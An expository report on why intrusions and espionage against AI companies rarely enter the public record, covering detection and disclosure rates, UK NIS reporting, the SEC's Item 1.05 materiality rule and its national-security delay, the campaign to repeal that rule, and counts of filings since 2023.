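# Intrusions that are detected but not disclosed: breach-reporting rules and espionage against AI companies

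## Where an intrusion drops out of the public record

An intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's computer systems or data, whether or not anyone notices. Breach-reporting rules are laws that require the victim to notify investors, a regulator, a security agency or the people whose personal data the intruder took. Each rule applies only under certain conditions. A company that finds an intrusion meeting none of these conditions may usually keep it private, and often has reason to, because news of a break-in can damage its reputation.

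These rules affect what outsiders can know about espionage against AI companies. Few cases are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The report also mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

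Yet the companies act as though they are targets. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting from the intelligence services to counter foreign spies. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, security reviews rated both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

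The public list of intrusions at AI companies may be short because spies seldom break in, because they break in often without being noticed, or because companies notice and keep quiet. OpenAI kept quiet in 2023 after a hacker got into its internal messaging. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) reports that executives told staff and the board but not the public, and Fortune (2024) reports that they did not tell the FBI either. This case shows that a company can detect an intrusion and not disclose it, but working out how much such silence shortens the list requires knowing where incidents drop out of the public record.

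### From intrusion to database entry

In the usual account, from *Examining the causes and costs of cyber incidents* (Romanosky, 2016), an incident reaches the record in three steps: someone detects it, someone reports it, and a database records it. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* (Guo, Zhang and Quan, 2025) uses this account to explain why insurers are short of data. It treats detection as a technical problem and reporting as largely a regulatory one, because companies have little incentive to report incidents voluntarily. For an intrusion at a company, it helps to divide the path into seven stages: intrusion, detection, investigation, legal assessment, confidential report, public disclosure and entry in a database.

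The attacker makes the first decision, about how noticeable the intrusion will be. A gang that encrypts a company's files wants the victim to know at once, but a spy usually wants to keep access and so has good reason to leave the systems running as before.

An intrusion counts as detected once the victim knows of it, either because its own security staff noticed something or because an outsider (a security firm, the police, a customer) did and told them. Guo and colleagues cite an IBM survey in which the average data breach took more than 200 days to detect. That average can include only breaches that were eventually found. Those that are never found drop out of the public record at this stage.

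Security staff, often with a hired firm, then investigate the intrusion and decide how far back to look and when to stop. If the logs are poor, the company may know that someone got in but never learn what they copied. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari, 2022) lists this failure among the reasons that incidents surface late, along with failing to notice them and keeping them quiet for fear of reputational damage.

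The company's lawyers then check whether the findings require disclosure. They consider whether the intruder took personal data, whether a reasonable investor would think the matter important, and whether an essential service stopped. If the answer to all three is no, the company may have no duty to tell anyone, and its executives decide whether to disclose. Lawyers can more easily answer no when the investigation was not thorough.

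If a reporting duty does apply, or if the company wants help, it may send a confidential report to a regulator, agency or police force, which does not publish it. Disclosure of many incidents can stop there.

Public disclosure is any statement that tells the public about an incident at a named victim. Executives normally control it, but a journalist, a former employee, a customer, a security firm or the attacker can disclose the incident first. Security firms in particular publish what they see of attackers' campaigns. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) relays an account that came from the security firm Proofpoint rather than from the people targeted. In that account, a China-aligned group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal the logins of AI policy experts.

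Database maintainers make the last decision about whether an intrusion enters the public record. Guo and colleagues describe the main public databases. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collects breaches that US companies have reported under health-privacy and state notification laws. Researchers at the University of Maryland scrape websites that publish news of incidents. Volunteers feed the VERIS Community Database, where only about 3,000 of more than 10,000 records carry a medium or high confidence rating. An intrusion that triggered no notification law and drew no press has no obvious way into any of them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matches AI incidents to corporate filings, acknowledges that the incident databases it uses rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

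Some intrusions do reach the public record. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes a recent case. Fireworks, which sells AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers, discovered a breach on October 6, 2026 and hired Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 to investigate. The investigators traced it to a well-known criminal group that was after money and had stolen billing information and access credentials. Later that month, attackers got in again through a cloud provider and reached customer data. Fireworks notified the affected customers and published a notice, and one customer, the software company Notion, published its own. The breaches became public at least partly because customers needed to know that criminals had their credentials, and once they knew, Fireworks could no longer count on secrecy. If an intruder had copied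 only the company's own research, customers would have had no reason to hear of it.

Even incidents that eventually become public can take years to do so. Marriott reported its major 2014 breach in 2018, and Sangari puts the delay in some cases at five to ten years. Databases therefore tend to show a fall in incidents over the most recent years, which may only reflect reports that have not yet arrived. This problem affects a 2026 count of AI espionage more than most counts, because AI companies have been prominent targets for only a few years.

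### The arithmetic of missing cases

Two rates summarise all this. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of intrusions that the victim comes to know of. The disclosure rate, *p*, is the share of detected intrusions that become public by any route, including leaks. If *N* is the number of intrusions in some period, the number of public cases, *K*, is

*K* = *N* × *d* × *p*

Suppose that intruders get into AI companies 100 times, that the victims detect half of the intrusions (*d* = 0.5), and that one in ten of the detected intrusions becomes public (*p* = 0.1). The public learns of 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 cases. The victims, and anyone they told in confidence, know of 45 more. Only the intruders know of the other 50.

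These numbers are invented, and quite different ones give the same result:

| Intrusions (*N*) | *d* | *p* | Public cases (*K*) | Known only to victims | Known to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The five public cases alone don't show which of these situations is real, and the difference matters for policy. A law that forced companies to publish every intrusion they detect would raise the count from 5 to 50 in the first row but only from 5 to 10 in the second, where few intrusions are detected. A *p* of 0.1 may not be too pessimistic, since Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, cite an estimate that only about 3 per cent of cyber incidents become public.

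Averages like that one can mislead because the rates differ by type of attack, and the attacks that are easiest to notice are often also the hardest to hide. Suppose there are 50 ransomware attacks with *d* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.4, and 50 cases of espionage with *d* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.05 (invented figures again). On average, 18 of the ransomware attacks and half a case of espionage become public. For the two groups combined, *d* is 0.55 and *p* is about 0.34. An analyst who applied these combined rates to the espionage would expect about nine public cases, find one or none, and wrongly conclude that spies were not targeting these companies.

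Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, consider it a basic error to treat sparse data on AI incidents in general as an absence of harm. They describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a public database, with biases that multiply from one filter to the next. Still, the true number of intrusions cannot be lower than the number of genuine cases on public record.

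### What a spy would take

Model weights are the obvious target. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls them the end product of a developer's entire investment and argues that an adversary who stole them could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards, many of which are in the weights.

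Training methods are also worth stealing, because a rival can use them to build its own next model instead of running a copy of someone else's last one. Researchers' discussions of what to try and what has failed are valuable too. The 2023 intruder at OpenAI took details of OpenAI's technology from messages without reaching the systems where the company builds its models. An intelligence agency may care more about customer data than about the model, because businesses and officials put confidential material into AI services.

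Rivals can get some of what they want without breaking in. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies say the six companies sent millions of requests to American models through paid accounts, cloud providers and a grey market of proxies. This breaks the American companies' terms of use but involves no entry into their internal systems, so it does not count towards *N*. It may reduce *N* slightly, since a company that can buy access to a model's abilities has less need to steal the model.

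### Why espionage is easy to miss

*The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of research on security in Australian small businesses, contrasts ransomware, which makes a computer unusable, with the many attacks that have no obvious symptoms, and notes that it takes active monitoring to see data being copied out. AI companies have far better security staff than small businesses do, but they face the same problem, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Copying a full set of weights may be easier to spot than reading a few research messages, because the files are so large, so *d* probably varies a good deal even within espionage.

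The same quietness lowers *p*. A ransomware gang has a reason to publicise its victims, because the threat of exposure helps it get paid, and customers notice an outage. Stolen customer records may turn up for sale, and in many places the law requires the company to tell the people in them. Guo and colleagues point to research showing that the number of recorded US breaches grew substantially after states began to pass such laws. A spy leaves no ransom note and doesn't want to sell what was taken. Research memos and weight files also don't usually contain the personal data that would trigger a notification law, though a spy who reads company email may well pick some up.

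### Telling an authority and telling the public

A duty to report intrusions does not necessarily add anything to the public record. A confidential report lets a government warn other targets and count cases, but it does not change *K*.

Under Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, there can be a wide gap between what the government knows about intrusions and what the public can find out. Operators of essential services must report serious disruptions to the regulator for their sector. The regulators pass reports on to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which is exempt from freedom-of-information law. To find out what companies had reported in 2024, Ali and Hicks sent 22 information requests, mostly to the regulators. Some refused to describe the attacks, in one case on national security grounds, and the Northern Irish authorities released only totals, after negotiation.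 The requests turned up 103 reports, 30 of them about cybersecurity. For the year to August 2024, GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 incidents that it classed as "highly significant" or "significant".

Ali and Hicks infer that around two-thirds of the serious incidents may have escaped the NIS rules. The comparison is rough because the two periods only partly overlap, the Centre also handles incidents at organisations that the rules do not cover, and its classes do not match the regulators' thresholds. One error makes the estimate too low instead, because five of the 30 reports came from a breach at a single supplier, SMS-Teknik.

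For espionage, the reporting trigger matters more than the total. For most operators the duty begins when an incident has "a significant impact on the continuity" of the service. Six health incidents in England met that threshold in 2024: five ransomware attacks and a power cut. Ali and Hicks also reviewed that year's advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies, and five of the 14 that described real attacks concerned espionage. The agencies choose which attacks to write about, so this proportion doesn't show how common espionage is. Still, an intrusion that only involves reading documents would not meet a continuity test. The guidance for digital services counts a loss of confidentiality only when it affects more than 15,000 UK users, so it would not cover the theft of a training method, which affects no users.

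## How the SEC rule decides which incidents must be filed

The main US rule for making intrusions public depends on whether investors would care about the incident, not on whether a service stopped. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the rule in July 2023 as Release 33-11216. A company that suffers a material cybersecurity incident must now describe it under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between their regular financial reports. Anyone can read these filings online.

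Before the new rule, no SEC disclosure rule mentioned cybersecurity explicitly. Guidance from 2011 and 2018 told companies that their general duties to investors could cover a serious breach. In the release explaining the new rule, the SEC (2023) concluded that companies were still disclosing too little. Its staff found 35 reports of material cybersecurity incidents among the 71,505 Form 8-K filings made in 2022. Disclosure was also slow. Companies that disclosed breaches in 2021 had taken an average of 42 days to discover them and another 80 days to make them public.

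### Who must file, and about what

The rule applies to companies that must file regular reports with the SEC. Most are listed on a US exchange, but an unlisted company must also register if it has enough assets and shareholders. The SEC counted about 7,300 operating companies that use its domestic forms and 1,174 foreign companies that use separate ones. Larger companies had to comply from December 18, 2023, and smaller ones from June 15, 2024.

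A privately owned AI developer that does not meet those registration thresholds has no duty under Item 1.05, however valuable it is. A listed company that holds a stake in the developer would not normally have to report a break-in there either, because the rule covers systems that the listed company itself owns or uses. But when a private company prepares to sell shares to the public, it should consider, under the 2018 guidance that is still in force, whether past incidents are important enough to describe in its registration statement, the document it must publish before the sale.

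For the companies it covers, the SEC rule's broad definition of an incident includes any unauthorised occurrence on a company's information systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the systems or the information on them. Commenters asked the SEC to limit the definition to cases of actual harm, but it refused. A spy who only reads research memos still puts the memos' confidentiality at risk, so the intrusion is an incident under the US rule, although it would not meet Britain's continuity test.

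The definition also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own, such as a cloud provider's servers. The SEC reasoned that a company could otherwise escape the rule by contracting out all its computing. But the company has to report only what it knows, and the rule generally doesn't require it to question its provider outside their usual channels of communication.

A long espionage campaign may consist of many small break-ins, none of them important alone. The SEC first proposed that companies track immaterial incidents and report them if they became material together. One commenter thought this especially necessary against skilled intruders who extract intellectual property over time. Many companies replied that they experience too many minor events to track, and the SEC dropped the proposal. Instead, it added "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" to the definition of an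 incident. If one attacker breaks in repeatedly, the company has to judge whether the series as a whole is material. This only helps if the company realises that the break-ins are connected, which may be hard when the intruder is careful.

### The four-day deadline

A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, not of the intrusion or its detection. Suppose a company finds an intruder on Monday, March 2, 2026, investigates, and decides on Thursday, April 16 that the incident is material. Its filing is due on Wednesday, April 22. If the company files that day, 51 days after detection, it may have complied fully with the rule.

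The SEC requires companies to make the decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The proposed rule was stricter and required a decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", but companies objected that this would push them to judge incidents before they had the facts. The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or rewriting procedures to allow more time. A company also may not wait for complete information when it already knows enough to decide. If an intruder has reached what the company considers its "crown jewels", or has copied large quantities of particularly important data, the company may be able to decide while the investigation continues.

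That last example would fit the theft of model weights better than the theft of a few research messages. The rule sets no fixed limit on the time between detection and decision, so investigators who can't tell what a quiet intruder copied could reasonably spend months finding out.

A company can warn the FBI, or other companies at risk, as soon as it discovers an intrusion without starting the deadline for filing publicly. The SEC said that sharing information in this way does not in itself amount to a finding that the incident is material. A company may therefore report an intrusion confidentially weeks before it decides whether to file publicly.

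A company that decides an incident is immaterial files nothing under Item 1.05, and it does not have to publish that decision or send it to the SEC. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company found a theft and judged it immaterial or found nothing.

### What goes into the filing

Item 1.05 requires a company to describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or reasonably likely material impact, including on the company's finances. The SEC had proposed a longer list, which included whether the intruder stole or altered data, whether the incident was continuing and whether the company had fixed the problem. Some commenters wanted companies to report losses of intellectual property as well. Others warned that details would help attackers, and the SEC cut the list.

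Companies therefore don't have to state specifically in a filing whether research or source code was stolen. The SEC expected that some incidents would still call for a discussion of stolen intellectual property, but it left companies to decide when as part of their materiality analysis. Companies may also omit technical details that would hinder their response to the incident.

If the company does not yet have some of the required information, its filing must say so. The company must then file an amendment within four business days after it determines the missing facts or they become available. It does not have to report every later discovery, but it may have to correct a statement that turns out to have been untrue when it was made. Since December 2024, companies have also had to tag Item 1.05 filings in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier for researchers to collect.

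The penalties for not filing are limited. A company that misses the deadline keeps its right to use a short form for selling new securities, and failing to file is not by itself fraud under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. The SEC can still act against a company for not filing a required report. But the company is also liable for misleading statements in what it does file, so cautious lawyers have a reason to prefer a short filing or, in a doubtful case, none.

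Foreign companies have a weaker duty. They must file on Form 6-K any information about a material incident that they disclose or publicise in another country, to a stock exchange or to their shareholders. These filings therefore mostly repeat what is already public elsewhere. European companies may have to announce incidents at home anyway, because the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires them to publish price-sensitive information promptly. Canadian companies that qualify for a special arrangement with the SEC can follow Canadian disclosure standards instead.

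### The materiality test

For cybersecurity incidents, the SEC uses the materiality test that the US Supreme Court set out in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), rather than a special definition. That case concerned what shareholders needed to know before voting on the sale of their company's assets. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's decision. The Court also described a material fact as one that would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available to the shareholder.

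The test excludes facts that a shareholder might find interesting but not important. According to National Law Review's *SEC Launches Comprehensive Review to Reform Regulation S-K* (2026), the Court warned that an "avalanche" of immaterial disclosure does not benefit investors. But the Court also wanted companies to resolve doubts in favour of investors. The SEC repeated that instruction in 2023 and added that such doubts "will be commonplace".

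*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied that it was in merger talks when it was. The Supreme Court applied the *TSC* test and held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its magnitude, judged against the company's activity as a whole. A small chance of a merger could matter because a merger would transform the company. The Court also observed that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless the company has a duty to speak. Item 1.05 creates such a duty, but only for material incidents.

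Some commenters asked for a numerical threshold, such as losses above a given share of revenue. The SEC refused because an incident can be material without crossing any financial threshold. It told companies to consider qualitative factors, such as harm to reputation, to relationships with customers or suppliers, and to competitiveness. The SEC also explained that a company whose intellectual property is stolen may suffer no immediate harm but may foresee harm over time as the thief sells the information to others. The company can therefore find the incident material before any harm occurs.

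### Why stolen research can fail the test

The SEC rule covers espionage on paper, but a company's lawyers could often conclude in good faith that a theft of research or source code was immaterial.

One reason is that the theft may cost the company very little at first. The company still has its research, its products still work and its customers have no reason to leave. It does not have to pay again to develop the model that was copied, and its bills for investigators and better security may be tiny compared with its revenue.

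Competitive harm may be large, but it is hard to predict. It depends on whether the thief passes the material to a rival and whether the rival can use it. The rival might have worked out the same methods within months anyway, or the methods might soon be obsolete. Harm is easier to assess in the SEC's example of stolen intellectual property because the thief sells it. An intelligence agency may keep what it takes or share it quietly with a domestic company, and the victim may never learn which.

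The size of the company also matters. Suppose a spy copies research from a company worth $3 trillion, and executives estimate a 10 per cent chance that a rival will use it to take $10 billion of business. The expected loss is 0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion, or about 0.03 per cent of the company's value. For a company worth $30 billion, the same expected loss would be over 3 per cent. These figures are invented, and courts do not calculate materiality this way, but the example shows how a theft that would alarm investors in a specialised AI developer could look minor at a technology conglomerate.

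Evidence on share prices supports the same conclusion. The SEC cited a study in which companies' shares fell by an average of 0.84 per cent, relative to similar stocks, in the three days after they announced a cyberattack. The average loss was $495 million, which implies an average company value of about $59 billion. At a $3 trillion company, the same loss would be less than 0.02 per cent of its value. A biotechnology trade group argued that even a fall of 0.8 per cent would be indistinguishable from a typical share's daily movements. The SEC answered that the study had allowed for how similar shares moved, so the fall was a real reaction to the news.

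Another study that the SEC cited found a strong market reaction to breaches of confidential data and no significant reaction to other breaches. This suggests that investors care about secrets. But confidential data can mean customer records as well as research, so the finding does not show how investors would react to the theft of research alone. Both studies also cover only attacks that became public, and investors might have reacted differently to the attacks that companies kept private.

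There are good arguments for treating some thefts as material anyway. If a company's value depends on having a better model than its rivals, a reasonable shareholder would surely want to know that a foreign government has a copy of the weights. The instruction to resolve doubts in investors' favour also supports disclosure. But managers make the decision, and the SEC noted that they may be reluctant to release news they expect to hurt the share price.

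The test also screens out most ordinary breaches. One commenter on the 2022 proposal defended the existing low rate of disclosure by citing a study that found fewer than 1 per cent of cybersecurity breaches to be material. If that figure is roughly right, Item 1.05 can do little to raise the overall disclosure rate, *p*, even if every company complies. Its effect may be smaller still for espionage, because the harm is so uncertain.

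### The national-security delay

A company that has found an incident material can postpone its filing if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that publishing the news would put national security or public safety at substantial risk. The risk must come from the disclosure itself, so a foreign government's theft of important technology does not qualify simply because the theft harmed national security.

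The request to delay disclosure usually begins with the company. *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a joint letter from the securities-industry association SIFMA and four banking associations, describes the procedure set by the Justice Department and the FBI. As soon as the company determines that the incident is material, it contacts the FBI, the Secret Service, CISA, the Department of War or the agency responsible for its sector and supplies details. The Justice Department then has to decide quickly, because the company's four-business-day filing period has already begun. Other agencies may also ask for a delay, but only the Attorney General can grant one.

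The Attorney General can delay a filing by up to 30 days from its due date, and then by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, and only for national security, the Attorney General can add a final period of up to 60 days, for a maximum of 120 days in total. After that, only the SEC can allow more time, by a special order. Telecommunications companies have a separate exception of up to seven business days, because a Federal Communications Commission rule requires them to tell law enforcement about some breaches before telling anyone else.

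AT&T learned on April 19, 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call records. The Justice Department approved a delay in filing on May 9 and again on June 5, and AT&T filed its report on July 12, 84 days after learning of the claim. The stolen records covered the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers. AT&T told investors that it did not expect a material effect on its finances but still filed under Item 1.05, which shows that companies sometimes treat an incident as material for reasons other than its effect on finances.

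The second case is closer to the kind of espionage that worries AI companies. F5, a listed company whose products manage and protect network traffic for large organisations, learned on August 9, 2025 that a nation-state hacker had got into its systems. The hacker had kept access for a long time and taken source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. The Justice Department approved a delay on September 12, and F5 disclosed the intrusion on October 15, 67 days after detecting it. Silence would have put F5's customers at risk, because they run that code on their own networks and needed to install security updates. A company that lost only internal research would not face the same pressure to disclose.

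The Justice Department first approved a delay 20 days after detection in the AT&T case and 34 days after detection in the F5 case. An approved delay adds to the time a company spends assessing the incident. There may be other delays that outsiders do not know about, because Item 1.05 does not explicitly require the eventual filing to mention one. Even so, the provision can explain only a temporary gap in the public record. An incident from 2024 or early 2025 that is still secret in December 2026 is much more likely to have been judged immaterial, or never detected, than to be covered by a delay from the Attorney General.

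### The campaign to repeal Item 1.05

The SEC's two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, opposed the rule from the start. Peirce argued that it exceeded the SEC's authority and could help criminals, while Uyeda objected to giving cybersecurity more prominence than other business risks. Members of Congress tried to overturn the rule in November 2023 and failed, according to *The future of the SEC’s cybersecurity disclosure rules* (Anagnosti and Llewellyn, 2025). Efforts to repeal it intensified in 2025, after the SEC gained a Republican majority.

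On May 22, 2025, five financial associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement on Form 6-K. They were the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute, the Independent Community Bankers of America, the Institute of International Bankers and SIFMA. They complained mainly that public filings undermine confidential reporting. According to SIFMA, financial companies must already report incidents confidentially under at least ten federal requirements, and these reports give the authorities time to assess a threat and warn other likely targets. A public filing can alert the attackers before the authorities finish and draw in others who want to exploit the same weakness.

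This argument applies with some force to espionage. A spy who reads that the victim has found an intrusion can erase evidence, change methods or move to another part of the network. During the original consultation, an aerospace trade association warned that intelligence agencies may not want an intruder to know it has been detected. The SEC accepted that some risk of tipping off attackers would remain, but considered it justified by investors' need for timely information. It also pointed out that companies do not have to reveal technical details.

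The petitioners also considered the national-security delay too narrow and too complicated. Most state breach laws let law enforcement postpone notices more easily. SIFMA adds in its 2026 letter that the procedure does not reliably prevent harmful disclosures, though it cites only the associations' experience in general terms. It also argues that small companies find the process especially hard because they must approach federal agencies while still trying to contain the attack.

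Some of the petition's other arguments apply more to ransomware than to espionage. Gangs have threatened to report victims to the SEC if they do not pay, but a spy who wants to stay hidden would not make that threat. The associations also fear that early filings will give insurers grounds to refuse claims and shareholders material for lawsuits. They describe confusion over which incidents belong under Item 1.05. Some companies used it for incidents they did not consider material, and in May 2024 a senior SEC official reminded them that it is not for voluntary disclosures.

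The SEC has a public page for responses to the petition, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. In 2023, before the petition, the SEC made a detailed case for mandatory disclosure. It argued that late news leaves investors trading at the wrong price and lets insiders, or the hackers themselves, profit from what others do not know. It also argued that executives weigh only the costs and benefits to their own company, so they disclose less than would be useful to everyone else. Confidential reports to the government solve neither problem because investors never see them.

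Much of the disagreement is about what companies would do without Item 1.05. SIFMA argues that they would still disclose material incidents, either in their regular reports or under Item 8.01, the part of Form 8-K for events that a company reports by choice. It predicts "fewer but more meaningful reports". But companies already reported incidents this way before 2023, and the SEC adopted the rule because it found their disclosures late and inconsistent. A company whose files were copied, but which had no outage or personal-data breach to explain, would probably be among the first to stop filing. But if companies rarely consider such thefts material, few espionage cases are in the public record now, and repeal would remove few of them.

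SIFMA's fallback proposal could matter just as much. If the SEC keeps its separate rule on annual cybersecurity disclosures, known as Item 106, the associations want it to adopt the threshold that US banking regulators use. An incident would count only if it caused actual harm and materially disrupted or degraded the company's operations, or was reasonably likely to do so. Item 1.05 borrows its definition of an incident from Item 106, so the change could narrow both rules unless the SEC gave them separate definitions. Quietly copying research doesn't disrupt operations, so a theft could fall outside the rule before anyone asked whether investors would care.

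The 2026 letter was a response to a wider review. In January, SEC Chair Paul Atkins asked for comments by April 13 on Regulation S-K, the rules that govern most of what companies disclose outside their financial statements. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) said the aim was to focus on material information and "avoid compelling the disclosure of immaterial information". The associations asked the SEC to repeal not only Item 106, which is part of Regulation S-K, but also Item 1.05, which is part of Form 8-K.

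By early December 2026, the SEC had apparently neither proposed nor adopted a change to Item 1.05. Its known proposals that year dealt mainly with other subjects. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) lists plans to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, simplify company categories and the process for selling securities, and rescind the climate disclosure rules. On November 13, the SEC proposed changes to executive pay disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). A broader proposal to "rationalize" disclosure may follow, and Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* names cybersecurity as a potential topic.

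The plan for six-monthly reports could affect the disclosure of intrusions even if the SEC leaves Item 1.05 alone for now. Opponents of Item 1.05 argue that companies can adequately disclose incidents in their regular reports. If the SEC adopted the plan and later repealed Item 1.05, investors in some companies could wait up to twice as long for the next regular report.

Repealing the rule would take time. According to Anagnosti and Llewellyn, the SEC would have to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons for the change. A new policy preference could be a valid reason, but the SEC would also have to address its earlier findings, including that companies disclosed too little when disclosure was largely voluntary.

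## What listed companies have filed since December 2023

Companies have rarely used Item 1.05, and they used it most in its first few months. edgar.tools' *Cybersecurity Disclosures*, a commercial dataset built from the SEC's public filings, lists 71 filings by 48 companies up to June 15, 2026. Of these, 49 are original filings and 22 are amendments.

| Period | Original filings | Amendments |
|---|---|---|
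| December 18–31, 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 24 | 14 |
| 2025 | 15 | 4 |
| January 1 – June 15, 2026 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 49 | 22 |

An independent search produced almost the same total. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the events described in 292,984 Form 8-K filings from January 2022 to June 2026. It found 48 filings about cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05. It searched by content rather than by item number, so it also found incidents that companies had reported elsewhere on the form, for a total of 309 filings.

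Since the rule took effect, about two thirds of these filings have used items other than 1.05, mainly Item 8.01. If the 48 filings under Item 1.05 are the remaining third, companies have made roughly 145 incident filings under the new rule, or about five a month. They made about 165 in the two years before it, or about seven a month. The rule may therefore have changed where and how companies report incidents without making them report more often. These figures are rough because one incident can produce several filings and some of the labels are wrong. In a sample covering all event types, about 73 per cent of the labels were correct, according to a stronger model.

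Some published totals mix counts of companies with counts of filings. The compliance website compliancehub.wiki reports that 54 companies made 80 filings between December 18, 2023 and January 19, 2025, but it lists only 26 under Item 1.05 and 34 under Item 8.01, which add up to 60. The total of 80 appears to come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini and includes amendments and updates. The 26 and the 34 match figures in *Lessons Learned* (2025), from the law firm Debevoise, which counts companies rather than filings. In edgar.tools' list, companies made 41 filings under Item 1.05 in that period, of which 26 were originals and 15 were amendments.

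A more recent Debevoise count has a similar problem. According to compliancehub.wiki (2026), it found that 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 between December 2023 and May 21, 2026, including five that had filed under both. But Debevoise had already found 26 companies under Item 1.05 by the end of 2024, and edgar.tools lists 14 companies with original filings in 2025 alone. The figure of 29 matches edgar.tools' list if the count begins in late May 2024, when the SEC's staff told companies to use Item 1.05 more sparingly.

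### The staff statement of May 2024

Many of the first companies to file did so without having determined that their incidents were material. *Form 8-K Item 1.05 Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2024) reports that 11 companies had filed by March 28, 2024, and that nine of them identified no material impact. Eight filed within four business days of detecting the incident, although the rule gave them time to assess it first. The law firm Perkins Coie (2024) called such filings "abundance of caution" disclosures.

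On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, the director of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 this way. He encouraged them in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024) to report an incident under another item, such as Item 8.01, if they considered it immaterial or had not yet decided whether it was material. Otherwise, he argued, investors might mistake minor incidents for serious ones, or the reverse. He added that he did not want to discourage voluntary reports.

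The statement did not change the law. A company that files under Item 8.01 must still decide whether the incident is material and, if it is, file again under Item 1.05. Debevoise found three companies that moved from Item 8.01 to Item 1.05 in 2024.

SEC staff followed up with 14 letters to companies between May 24 and July 26, 2024. The staff asked why companies had used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not found material, and asked for more detail about non-financial harm. AT&T, which had reported the theft of its call records under Item 1.05, argued that an incident could be material even if the company had no material impact to describe, but the staff disagreed.

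After the statement, companies quickly shifted from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01. According to Debevoise, 17 companies filed under Item 1.05 in the five months before the statement and nine in the rest of 2024, while the number filing under Item 8.01 rose from six to 28. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), whose count starts in April 2024, shows a similar split, with 26 companies under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05.

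By Debevoise's figures, about four and a half companies a month reported under the two items combined before the statement, and five a month did after it. The statement therefore seems to have moved reports from one item to the other rather than stopped them. But smaller companies came under the rule in June 2024, and several car dealers reported the same attack on CDK Global, their software supplier. Without these additional reports, the combined number might have fallen.

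The move to Item 8.01 makes incidents harder to find, because companies also use that item for clinical trial results, completed mergers and much else. A researcher has to read the filings rather than search for one item.

### What the filings contain

Most of the filings describe attacks that would have been hard to hide. edgar.tools analysed 71 filings and found that 68 per cent reported disruption to the business, such as systems going offline or factories slowing down. It classed 21 per cent as ransomware, 38 per cent as confirmed data theft and 27 per cent as intrusions without confirmed theft. Debevoise suggests that disruption is easier to identify early than damage to finances or reputation. Executives get no such early sign when an intruder quietly copies data.

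Few companies reported serious harm. Of the 26 companies that Debevoise studied, seven identified a material impact in their original filing and two more did so in an amendment. Five of the seven filed after the staff statement, as one would expect if companies had begun to reserve Item 1.05 for serious incidents. Even fewer companies put a figure on the harm. The doughnut company Krispy Kreme reported a $10 million reduction in one measure of its earnings. It gave the figure in a later report and never amended its original Form 8-K, according to compliancehub.wiki.

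Companies were more willing to say that an intruder had reached data than to say which data. Twenty of Debevoise's 26 companies reported that intruders had accessed or stolen data, such as customer records or company email. Six described the data in their original filing and nine did so in an amendment. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies report quickly but give little more than "the bare minimum" of detail.

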